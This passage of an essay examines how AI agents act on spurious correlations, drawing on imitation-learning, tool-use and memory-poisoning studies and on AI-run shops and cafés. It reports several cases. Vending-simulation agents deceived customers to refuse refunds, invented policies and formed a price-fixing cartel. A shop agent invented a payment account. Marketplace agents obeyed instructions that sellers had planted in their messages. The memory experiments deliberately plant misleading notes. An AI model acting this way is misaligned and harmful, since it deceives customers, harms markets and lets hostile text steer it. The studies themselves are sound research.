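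They also cite other researchers' driving experiment in a realistic video game. A network that was given the car's recent path had a lower prediction error on recordings than one that wasn't (0.83 against 0.99), but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. It averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although these numbers varied widely. Testing on recordings didn't reveal the problem because the expert was driving in all of them, so the misleading correlation still held.

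Hiding the car's history is not always a good remedy, because the history can contain useful information. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. Ten inputs give 1,024 possible subsets to leave on, and each is a hypothesis about what the expert was responding to. They then find the best subset by letting the network act and scoring the results, or by asking the expert about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions. A hospital could use the second method without spending anything on bad orders, by asking an experienced buyer only about the weeks in which the candidate rules would lead to different orders.

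Agents that learn from people's preferences instead of their actions have a similar problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments by Tien and colleagues in which software learned what to reward from people's choices between pairs of robot movements. In all three tasks, the software learned to reward the wrong features, even when trained on many comparisons.

### When a model's own actions become evidence

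A language model writes text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it, including its own earlier output. When such a model chooses actions, it predicts each one partly from its own past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how this can lead the model to false conclusions about the world.

In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of what the expert opened and found, but the records omit how the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

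Now the model has to choose. It picks box 1 at random. In the records, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is a half:

P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½

The prize's location determined both what the expert opened and what the expert found. It did not affect the model's random choice, so that choice was not evidence about the location. An agent can therefore learn from the effects of its actions but not from having taken them.

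This mistake can outweigh real evidence. Suppose a hospital has two suppliers, a reliable one that delivers late 10% of the time and another that does so 50% of the time. The hospital's buyer knew which one was reliable and chose it for 95% of orders. A model trained on the buyer's records isn't told which supplier is reliable. It happens to order from supplier A, and the delivery is late. The table shows the probability the model should assign to A being reliable, and the probability it assigns if it treats its own orders as though the buyer had made them.

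| Orders from A, all late | Correct probability that A is reliable | Probability if the model counts its own orders as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 79% |
| 2 | 4% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 98% |

Each late delivery should divide the odds that A is reliable by five (50% ÷ 10%). But each order multiplies the odds by 19 (95% ÷ 5%), because the buyer was 19 times as likely to choose a reliable supplier. The model therefore becomes more confident in A with every late delivery.

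The problem disappears if the model's input includes whatever the expert knew, such as the suppliers' past delivery times. Otherwise, the model has to treat its own actions as interventions, which means leaving the factor of 19 out of the calculation. Ortega and colleagues show that developers can train a model to do this, but only if they know what caused the expert's choices.

Asking a model to act as the expert did in records that ended well, a popular shortcut, has the same problem. Some of those records ended well because conditions were good, and asking the model for a good outcome does not change the conditions it faces.

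### An irrelevant tag that triggers a search

Developers increasingly train language-model agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct final answers. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent trained this way may not discover which actions are useless, even though it chooses its own actions during training.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics questions. The model could use a web search, which helps with factual questions, and a Python interpreter, which runs code and helps with mathematics. In one set of training runs, the researchers added an irrelevant tag to every factual question but to none of the mathematics questions. The type of question was therefore a confounder, because it determined both whether the tag appeared and whether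 a search would help.

Yang and colleagues then gave the agent new mathematics questions with and without the tag. They repeated the experiment with three tags: a label that looked like an entry in a web index, the word "reference" in square brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers.

| Tag | Mathematics questions | Search rate without tag → with tag | Correct answers without tag → with tag |
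|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | Harder | 2.7% → 22.6% | 54.0% → 53.4% |
| Web index | School-level | 0.9% → 40.1% | 84.4% → 83.0% |
| Reference | Harder | 1.8% → 9.5% | 57.8% → 56.4% |
| Reference | School-level | 1.2% → 21.3% | 89.2% → 86.4% |
| Answer markers | Harder | 1.7% → 23.4% | 57.4% → 48.8% |
| Answer markers | School-level | 0.0% → 9.5% | 93.4% → 81.6% |

The largest effect was a 39.2-percentage-point increase in needless searches. The tags had almost no effect before training, or after training on untagged questions, so the agent must have learned to respond to them from the tagged examples.

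Correct final answers can hide this fault. On school-level questions, the web-index tag raised the search rate from under 1% to 40%, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 points because the agent could usually ignore the search results and still solve the problem. A developer who checked only the answers would probably have noticed nothing. The training reward also depended only on the answers, so it did not discourage unnecessary searches. If the tool were a paid credit check on suppliers, the agent might run unnecessary checks and still choose the right supplier, and the extra charges would be the only sign of the fault.

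The answer markers reduced accuracy by 11.8 points on school-level questions. Needless searches probably don't explain all of that drop, since the search rate rose by only 9.5 points.

In another set of runs, Yang and colleagues put tags that suggested computer code on the mathematics questions. These tags caused little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. The researchers think this is because the agent never learned to use Python well, and a tag can only trigger a habit that the agent has acquired. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

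If that is right, improving an agent's skill with a tool could make it more vulnerable to irrelevant cues. But the evidence is thin because it comes from comparing one tool that the agent learned to use with one that it did not. Skill alone was also not enough. Putting the code tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, so a tag had a large effect only if its wording also suggested searching.

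The strength of the correlation also mattered. With the answer markers, needless searches on the harder questions rose by 21.7 points when all the tagged training examples were factual questions, and by about 12 points when 80% or 90% were. At 70% and below, the effect almost disappeared. This suggests that developers can easily counter any cue they can identify by attaching it to enough training examples of other kinds.

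Yang and colleagues' own remedy doesn't require anyone to identify the cue. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each one that was not:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

The agent then searched on at most 0.3% of mathematics questions, with or without the tag, and its accuracy on tagged questions was higher in all six comparisons. But the published results for this remedy cover only mathematics, where searching is rarely useful, so they do not show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches on factual questions. The experiment used one small model and one training run per condition, so the exact figures could change if someone repeated it.

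### Memories that mislead

Many language-model agents keep a memory of notes on earlier tasks. Before acting, the agent retrieves the notes most similar to its current task. These notes can contain spurious correlations, which last much longer in memory than a mistake made in a single conversation.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests four memory systems with three mid-sized language models. The tasks come from four existing collections: household chores, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. The researchers put misleading notes into the agents' memories and measured how often the agents' reasoning followed them. They used three kinds of pattern, which the paper illustrates with examples from shopping:

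- *Explicit confounding* has a confounder that appears in the records. Reputable brands tend to have high star ratings and also to sell products that meet common requirements, so high ratings go with successful purchases.
- *Unmeasured confounding* has a confounder that nobody recorded. A seller with a large marketing budget may write descriptions full of words like "premium" and also stock products that meet standard requirements.
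- *Collider bias* is a selection effect. Products reach the top three search results by matching the request or by being cheap, so looking only at those results can create a false link between price and a good match.

The results for the shopping tasks with Qwen3.6-27B, another Alibaba model, were as follows.

| Memory system | Accuracy on clean tasks | Followed explicit confounding | Followed unmeasured confounding | Followed collider bias |
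|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 14.3% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| A-Mem | 44.3% | 51.4% | 38.7% | 62.5% |
| Mem0 | 68.4% | 55.1% | 43.9% | 77.3% |
| G-Memory | 78.9% | 58.4% | 47.3% | 81.7% |
| AriGraph | 83.5% | 63.8% | 52.1% | 86.4% |

Better memory systems made the agent more accurate on clean tasks but also more likely to follow misleading notes. According to the paper, these systems select notes by resemblance, so a system that is good at finding relevant notes is equally good at finding spurious ones.

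The comparison with the agent that had no memory is not quite fair because that agent never received the misleading notes. A fairer test would have put the same notes in its instructions. The experiment shows how agents respond to planted notes but doesn't measure how often ordinary use produces them. The paper calls unmeasured confounding the main weakness. That held for the shopping tasks with Meta's Llama 4, but agents using Qwen followed collider patterns most often.

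### What counts as spurious

The paper's rule for labelling a correlation spurious is open to question. The rule uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a correlation counts as spurious if no path of arrows leads from one thing to the other. A real causal link that is missing from the graph will therefore be mislabelled as spurious. For shopping, the researchers built the graph from only 81 recorded sessions and ruled out in advance any direct effect from a feature that the customer hadn't asked for.

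Star ratings are thus spurious partly by assumption. The assumption makes sense in these shopping tasks, where a purchase succeeds if the product meets stated requirements such as size and price, so a high rating can't make up for a bag being too small. But a real customer usually also wants a bag that lasts, and a rating may help predict that. The agent is choosing among products that already have ratings, not trying to change the ratings, so a good forecast may be all it needs, as with the umbrella.

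In one check of their labels, the researchers found that the correlation between ratings and successful purchases fell from 0.51 to 0.09 once they took brand into account. The rating therefore adds little for a buyer who already knows how reliable each brand is, though a buyer who doesn't could still learn something from it.

The collider example has a different problem, because looking only at the top three products would normally make the cheap ones seem like worse matches for the request. If a product can reach the top three by being cheap, the cheap products there need not match the request as well as the expensive ones. Similarly, in a catalogue that includes only products that are cheap or well made, the cheap ones tend to be worse made. The paper instead treats "this cheap, top-ranked product meets the requirement" as the false conclusion that the selection effect encourages. An agent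 that gave this "spurious" answer may have made a mistake, but probably not because of collider bias.

These objections matter more for interpreting the percentages than for deciding whether memory can mislead an agent. Many of the planted patterns are plainly irrelevant to the task, such as where in the kitchen an agent picked up a tomato it had to cool.

### How a stored error gathers support

When an agent acts on a spurious note, it records the result as another note. Suppose 90% of the waterproof bags in a shop satisfy customers, regardless of rating, and highly rated bags cost $10 more. The agent's first few notes happen to describe successful purchases of highly rated bags. It retrieves those notes, buys highly rated bags for the next 50 customers, and records about 45 more successes.

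Every note in the memory is true, but none records a purchase of cheaper bags, which would have satisfied just as many customers and saved $500. Without that comparison, the notes now seem to be strong evidence in favour of high ratings. The hotel's records had the same gap because it never tried charging $80 again. Some memory systems make this problem worse by strengthening the link between two things each time they appear together.

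*The Trap of Trajectory* also found that one misleading note can affect several later decisions. The agent's accuracy fell in the steps after it retrieved the note, but sometimes partly recovered.

The paper proposes a remedy called CAMEL, which changes how the memory compares notes. The system represents each note as a long list of numbers, and notes with similar numbers count as similar. CAMEL subtracts the average of all notes written in the same situation:

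adjusted note = original note − average of the notes from that situation

Two notes then no longer match just because they come from similar situations. CAMEL also stores notes based on how new their content is, regardless of whether the task succeeded, which avoids one source of selection bias. When the agent retrieves notes, CAMEL gives a lower rank to those whose numbers vary mainly from one situation to another.

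With Qwen and AriGraph on the shopping tasks, CAMEL reduced the share of collider patterns that the agent followed from 86.4% to 68.0%, which is still most of them. The shares for the other two kinds each fell by about 19 points, and accuracy on clean tasks rose from 83.5% to 91.1%. CAMEL assumes that anything the notes from one situation have in common is irrelevant, which will sometimes be wrong. A hospital's notes from an outbreak, for example, all have the outbreak in common, and the agent may need to know about it.

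### The argument that capable agents must understand causes

A mathematical result gives reason to hope that more capable agents will make fewer of these mistakes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes near-optimal decisions across a large enough range of changes to that environment. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be.

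Suppose an agent predicts the tides from moonlight, using a light meter to decide each night whether to move a boat into deeper water. It will make mistakes if someone installs floodlights. In a simulation, someone could also change the phase of the moon. An agent that still makes good decisions in both cases must be responding to the moon and not to the light. An observer could make many such changes in different combinations, note when this agent switches its decision, and work out which variables affect the tides and by how much. The proof uses this method.

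The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent has to do well under a very wide range of changes, including changes to each relevant variable and mixtures of them.
- The agent knows what has changed. Someone tells it about the floodlights, or it can find out.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. If moving the boat were always best, the agent would not need to know anything about tides.
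- The decision does not alter the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. Moving a boat does not affect the tide.

That last assumption excludes many of the purchases where causal mistakes matter most. A hospital that buys a dressing to prevent infections is trying to change the infection rate, so its decision is more like the rain dance than the umbrella. Later work has relaxed the assumption. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a result showing that robust agents learn causal models "even under mediation", which means the decision affects the outcome through other variables.

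The remaining assumptions may still fail for an agent that buys things in the real world. Nobody has tested such an agent under every relevant change, and benchmarks cover only a few. Nobody reliably tells the agent that a supplier has changed factories or that a rating now comes from paid reviewers, either. The theorem implies that any robust agent has a causal model, so an agent without one must fail under some of these changes. It does not guarantee that training will produce a robust agent.

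Success in the theorem also means doing well on the agent's objective. With the web-index tag, Yang and colleagues' agent made hundreds of pointless searches but answered school-level questions almost as well as without the tag. An agent can therefore be robust in the theorem's sense and still respond to irrelevant cues, as long as its objective doesn't penalize doing so.

A follow-up paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), proves that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough variety of many-step goals must have learned to predict what its actions do. The result covers actions that change the environment, but it assumes that the agent can see the environment's full state and that the rules stay the same. A purchasing agent sees only part of its market, and the market changes.

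### Asking models about cause and effect

Researchers also test causal reasoning by asking language models written questions, and the results depend heavily on the kind of question. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two familiar variables caused the other in 97% of cases. That same year, Jin and colleagues gave 17 language models abstract lists of correlations and asked whether a causal claim followed from them. The models did little better than chance. Those models are long out of date and their scores are no guide to current ones, but the two tests measure different abilities. A model can answer questions about familiar variables, such as altitude and temperature, by drawing on what people have written about them, but a purchasing agent often has to reason about a new supplier or product that nobody has written about.

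CausalT5K, a benchmark that Geng, Ouyang and colleagues published in 2026, tests for errors that matter more directly to an agent. One is "rung collapse", in which a model uses a correlation to answer a question about the effect of an intervention. The benchmark also tests whether models give in to a user who pushes a wrong answer, and whether they decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient.

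Even a good score on written questions may not carry over to an agent's decisions. The memory experiments can be read as a causal-reasoning test of recent models, since they include questions such as whether a high rating is enough reason to pick a product. Across the four task collections, Qwen3.6-27B followed the spurious pattern in 7% to 21% of cases without memory and 32% to 88% with it. Part of that gap comes from the planted notes, but it suggests that a model that usually avoids a causal error can still make one when its own records seem to support the error. None of the three models in that study was among the strongest available, and more capable ones may be harder to mislead.

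Researchers can test an agent's behaviour directly instead of asking the model to explain it. Yang and colleagues gave their agent the same question with and without a tag and counted its searches. A similar test for a shopping agent would show it the same products and change only their order, labels or ratings.

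## What language-model buying agents chose in tests and in real shops

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues ran this kind of test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures below describe the shopping agents of 2025. The method is still a good way to find out which features of a page an agent responds to, because in a real shop many things change at once and nobody sees what the agent would have bought if the page had looked different.

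### Eight products in random places

The researchers built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They copied eight Amazon listings for each of eight kinds of product, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent received a picture of the page and instructions to choose a good product for a typical person who had stated no requirements. It could not open any other pages, so it had to decide from the picture which product to put in the basket.

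For each kind of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, with the products in random order and their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews randomly changed. They also randomly tagged some products as "Sponsored", as "Overall Pick" (a recommendation from the shop) or with a warning that only a few were left. A product's position was unrelated to its quality, so an agent that favoured the top row was responding to an irrelevant cue.

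To measure how much each feature mattered, Allouah and colleagues gave every product a score:

V = position + tags + β₁ · ln(price) + β₂ · rating + β₃ · ln(reviews) + product constant

The constant covers whatever the researchers did not vary, such as the brand. The chance that the agent picks product j depends on its score relative to the others:

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) ÷ [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V₈)]

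This is a *conditional logit* model, which the researchers fitted to nearly 4,000 choices by each agent. Adding β to a product's score multiplies its odds of selection by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row had a coefficient of 1.224, which multiplies the odds by exp(1.224), or about 3.4. A product with a 10% chance of selection in the bottom row has odds of 1 to 9. Moving it to the top row, with nothing else changed, would raise its odds to 3.4 to 9, or a 27% chance.

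The last two columns of the table apply the model to eight identical products, each of which an unbiased agent would choose 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Top row multiplies odds by | "Overall Pick" multiplies odds by | "Sponsored" multiplies odds by | Chance in the best place | Chance in the worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.87 | 27% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.78 | 37% | 4% |
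| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | 6.7 | 0.77 | 20% | 6% |

All three models favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right.

The same coefficients show how large a price increase would cancel the benefit of the top row. The price would have to be multiplied by exp(β_row ÷ |β_price|), which for Claude is exp(1.224 ÷ 1.623), or 2.13. Claude would be as likely to choose a $21 mousepad in the top row as the same mousepad at $10 in the bottom row. The multiplier is 1.91 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini. The figures for Claude and GPT-4.1 are partly extrapolated, because few of the random price changes came close to doubling a price. Even so, being in the top row raised a product's score with Claude about as much as an extra quarter of a star in its ratings.

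In separate tests, the agents sometimes failed to choose a clearly better option. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 chose a more expensive one about 9% of the time. When one listing had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. Some agents dismissed a lower price as a display error or a temporary discount. These errors need not come from a spurious correlation, since the agent had the right information and failed to use it, but a preference for certain positions on the page could explain some of them.

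### Telling the agent to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues tried telling the agent not to be influenced by where a product appears, and then also told it that the user was price-sensitive. The table gives the factor by which being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of selection under each set of instructions.

| Model | Usual instructions | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price-sensitive |
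|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Most of the position effect remained when the models were told to ignore position. The paper describes the change for Claude as statistically insignificant, but that seems to be a mistake. The coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.045, so the drop is more than three standard errors. The change for GPT-4.1 is small enough to be chance.

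The sentence about price had a much larger effect because it made the agents far more sensitive to price. By the formula above, the premium that Claude would pay for a top-row product fell from about 105% to 11%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 97% to 7%. The "Overall Pick" tag lost nearly all its influence on both. So a clear statement of what the user wants may protect the user better than a warning about a particular cue. However, the sentence also cut Claude's sensitivity to ratings by more than half, which is bad for a user who cares about both price and durability.

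Position also mattered when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list of the same products. The odds of Claude choosing a product were about 7.5 times as high when it was listed first as when it was listed last. Telling Claude to ignore position only reduced this to 7.0. A shop therefore doesn't avoid the problem by sending data directly to agents instead of showing them a web page.

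### Where the habit came from

The experiment shows that position affected what the agents chose, but not why. One possible explanation is a spurious correlation in their training data. Shops tend to put popular and relevant products at the top, so in text and pictures from real shops, a high position goes with a good product. An agent trained on them could learn to favour the position itself, much as Yang and colleagues' agent learned to search when it saw a tag. Yang and colleagues controlled the training, so they could compare agents that had seen the tag with agents that had not, but nobody outside the companies can make that kind of comparison for these three models.

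Some of the results fit this explanation poorly. The three models preferred different columns, but they would probably have preferred the same ones if they had all learned from the same sort of shopping pages. Their preferences also changed quickly. An earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top. Gemini's top-row multiplier then rose from 1.4 to 1.9 between August and September 2025, although the model's name stayed the same. Language models often respond to the order of items in lists unrelated to shopping, so these preferences may not be specific to shopping. A spurious correlation learned from real shops is a plausible explanation, but not an established one.

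It was arguably reasonable for the agents to give some weight to a product's position and to the "Overall Pick" label, since they couldn't know that the mock shop ordered its products at random. In a real shop, a high position may carry some information, although many shops sell their best positions to advertisers, and the label probably carries more. But the agents could already see the price, the rating and the number of reviews, and whatever position adds to those is unlikely to justify paying double.

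Sellers can exploit such preferences without lying. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's title in each category, using only its real features. The new titles made no clear difference in three-quarters of the cases. But one rewrite, which added "large" to a mousepad's title and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front, raised the mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. The same title gained about 5 points with Claude and 2 points with Gemini, though the Gemini gain could have been chance.

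These results may not hold for newer models. Gemini's changes show that even an update can reverse a preference, so anyone deploying a shopping agent would have to repeat the test on the version they use and after each update. The test costs little because the agent never has to buy anything.

### Fast replies in Microsoft's marketplace

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published results from Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for services such as restaurant meals and home repairs. Language-model agents acting for customers search for businesses, ask them for offers and pay for one, while other agents act for the businesses. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, and the researchers put the advantage of speed over quality at 10 to 30 times.

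An agent's preference for the first offer may come from a spurious correlation, but it doesn't establish one. Arriving first, like being in the top row, is a cue that might go with good service in some real markets, and the agent may have learned that association. But it may also simply stop looking once it has an acceptable offer, which would be sensible if looking further took a lot of effort and careless if it took almost none. Holding back all the offers and delivering them together in a random order could separate the two explanations. An agent that merely stops early would then choose well, while one that responds to order would still favour whichever offer was listed first.

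Some of the models also paid businesses that had planted instructions in their messages. Randomising the order of the offers would not prevent this kind of manipulation.

### Twenty models told to maximise profit

The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a simulation whose results are easy to mistake for errors of judgement. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. They had 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, each run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Each agent started with $500 and a few snacks and drinks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

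Agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation in the product, and they invented company policies to avoid handling returns. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email one another. Three of them formed a price-fixing cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another selling below the agreed price.

The agents acted on causal relationships that were roughly correct, so a spurious correlation doesn't explain this behaviour. Refusing a refund does save money, and a cartel can raise prices. But the agents' objective left out everything else their owners would care about, and better causal estimates might have made them more effective at pursuing it. A real shop that refuses refunds may lose customers later, though, so an agent that counted only this month's saving would also be making a causal mistake. Soltes says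 the misconduct "was not an accident", citing the agents' written reasoning. Running the same models with a broader objective would test more directly how much the profit target contributed.

In the training experiments, Yang and colleagues discouraged needless searches by penalising them, but such a penalty can also discourage useful work unless the objective gives the agent a reason to do it. The vending agents paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for the text they processed, so thinking cost them money. Their reasoning logs show that they weighed refund requests with some care at first, but later dismissed most of them, often without reviewing them.

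### Anthropic's office shop and staff marketplace

In Project Vend, which began in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system. In about a month, the value of the business fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

The best-known purchases were cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. An employee asked for one, apparently as a joke, others followed, and the agent began to stock metal cubes in a shop that was meant to sell snacks. Employees did buy the cubes, but the shop lost money on them because the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. An agent that learns about demand from such requests will overestimate the demand for odd items, because the people who make those requests are not typical customers. That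 could have happened here, but a correct estimate of demand would not have prevented the loss.

Its other mistakes also had simpler explanations. The agent invented a payment account and told customers to send money to it. It let customers talk it into discounts and gave some items away. When someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were employees, it agreed and announced an end to the discounts, but was offering them again within days. In a later phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better tools and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business then mostly stopped losing money. Because Anthropic made several changes at once, this before-and-after comparison can't show how much any one of them helped.

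When a similar machine went to the *Wall Street Journal*, the newspaper's reporters "systematically manipulated the bot" until it had given away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In Anthropic's Project Deal, reported in 2026, Claude agents bargained to buy and sell personal belongings for 69 employees, who each had a $100 budget, and made 186 deals. In some runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person's agent a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model got better prices, but the people with the weaker one did not seem to notice, and Anthropic could detect the difference only because the assignment was random. No spurious correlation is evident in the agents' behavior. The risk is in how people judge the agents, because a user's satisfaction is poor evidence of a good purchase when the user never sees the deal another agent would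 have made.

### The San Francisco shop

In 2026 Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. The agent stocked many candles and ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers. In September, a Slashdot headline about a reporter's visit described the shop as having no customers, selling nothing useful and losing money fast.

The candles may reflect a spurious correlation. Gift shops often sell candles, and most descriptions of gift shops are of those that attracted enough customers to get noticed. An agent that has read many such descriptions could conclude that candles make a gift shop succeed, when the shops succeeded mostly because of their location and the owner's taste. The agent may instead have chosen candles because they keep well and are easy to order, or it may have forgotten how many it had. Andon Labs could test for the spurious correlation by giving the agent sales records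 in which candles sell badly and seeing whether it reorders them anyway. No pattern in retail data would lead an agent to order a thousand toilet-seat covers for a gift shop, so it seems more likely that the agent confused the quantity or the purpose.

Press accounts give conflicting figures for the shop's losses, and none of the totals is enough to establish what went wrong. A running total usually combines rent, wages, fitting out and unsold stock, and two totals are comparable only if they cover the same dates and treat those costs the same way. To judge the agent's buying, one would need to know what each item it ordered cost and how much of it sold.

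### Eggs, tomatoes and gloves in Stockholm

The café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026 is better documented. An agent nicknamed Mona manages it, and human baristas make the coffee. The Associated Press's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details itself. Mona arranged the electricity, internet and permits, hired staff, and opened accounts with wholesalers.

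The agent's first stock orders included 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the baristas told it they could not cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

A spurious correlation is plausible here. Most cafés buy eggs, so cafés and egg orders often appear together in the text language models learn from. That link depends on having a kitchen that can cook eggs, which this café lacked. The agent might have bought eggs because of the correlation, but it might equally have known that eggs need cooking and never checked the equipment. A test could give the agent a list of the café's equipment, with a stove on some copies and "no stove" on others. If the agent ordered eggs either way, it would be responding to the idea of a café,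 but if "no stove" stopped the order, it had only lacked information.

Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so the agent ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the café's sandwiches. It was right that canned tomatoes keep longer, but they are no use in a fresh sandwich.

The agent also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, quoted in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), suggested that the agent "completely forgets" an old order once it drops out of the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. If so, the agent lost a record it needed, whereas the memory experiments involved stored errors that gathered support. The remedy would be a stock list that the agent must read before it orders. But Petersson was speculating, and a single order in the wrong pack size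 would have left the same surplus.

Sweden relies on a digital identity system called BankID, which the agent could not use. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, the agent signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices because the supplier did not ask for BankID. The missing requirement really did allow the agent to sign, so it was not a misleading cue. The agent's mistake was to commit the café for three years when a person with a BankID could have compared suppliers in a few minutes.

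### The café's losses and its change of model

In May, the Associated Press reported that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of just over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs. In June, *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) described a screen in the café that showed a starting sum of 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, and a balance of 18,486 kronor, about $1,700. The starting sums may differ because Andon Labs added money in between, or because they count different things. Either way, the 93.8% loss on the screen includes the cost of opening a café, which a human manager would also have had to pay, so it is weak evidence about the eggs.

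By June, Andon Labs had replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT 5.5 to compare how the two models ran the business. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista, told Nextgov/FCW that the earlier agent had been relaxed and flexible. The new one checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. It still made mistakes with orders, such as arranging a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key or code and nobody was there to open the door.

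Profits before and after the change would be a poor way to compare the two models. Gemini ran the café while the business was paying its setup costs and attracting people curious about an AI manager. GPT 5.5 took over after the equipment had been bought, but it inherited Gemini's remaining stock and contracts. The time period is therefore a confounder, as ward risk was in the hospital. Andon Labs could instead switch models at random intervals, each long enough to use up the food the previous model had ordered before evaluating the new one. With only one café, it would need many intervals to detect a difference.

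### Whether the café stopped selling food by mistake

The café's agent has since reportedly stopped ordering fresh food after throwing a lot of it away over the summer, though this is unconfirmed. The decision resembles the case of the sandwich shop whose orders shrank with its recorded sales. The café's agent would have made the same mistake only if its fresh food had been selling out.

When food is left over at closing time, by contrast, everyone who wanted some could have bought it, so the day's sales are a fair record of demand. Unsold food was also a problem at the café before the summer. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and the agent agreed to stop having them made ahead.

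Trade was also very slow, with fewer than ten sales on most days by November, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Suppose the café has ten customers a day, each with a 20% chance of wanting a sandwich, and that a sandwich costs $1 and sells for $3, as in the earlier example. An extra sandwich is worth stocking if the chance of selling it is above one in three. That chance is 89% for the first sandwich, 62% for the second and 32% for the third, so the café should order two. But if the bakery's minimum order is twelve, the café would pay $12 to sell about $6 worth, so it would do better to order none.

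On this evidence, a deliberate attempt to save money explains the agent's decision to stop ordering better than censored demand does. Notes the agent wrote that day, before anyone asked for a reason, would be stronger evidence.

Censored demand (demand that sales records miss because an item was unavailable) could still make a sensible decision last too long. The Nextgov/FCW reporter asked for a cinnamon bun in June, learned that the agent had not ordered any, and had an oat-milk latte instead, so the till recorded only a coffee sale. In May, the baristas had sometimes had to take sandwiches off the menu because the agent had ordered the bread too late, so low sandwich sales on those days would not have reflected demand. A comparison of food sales with food waste also omits the coffee sales lost when customers leave because there is nothing to eat.

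Summer may also be a bad guide to the rest of the year, because many people leave Stockholm in July and food spoils faster in the heat. If an agent learned in August that sandwiches don't sell, that might not hold in other months. The baristas could write down each request for food they can't meet, and the café could offer a small amount of food on randomly chosen days and compare its total takings, including coffee, with those on other days. Offering two sandwiches a day would cost little. According to Tuutti, on many days the café already spends at least as much on running the language model as it earns from customers.

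### Seventy-two eggs with no known reason

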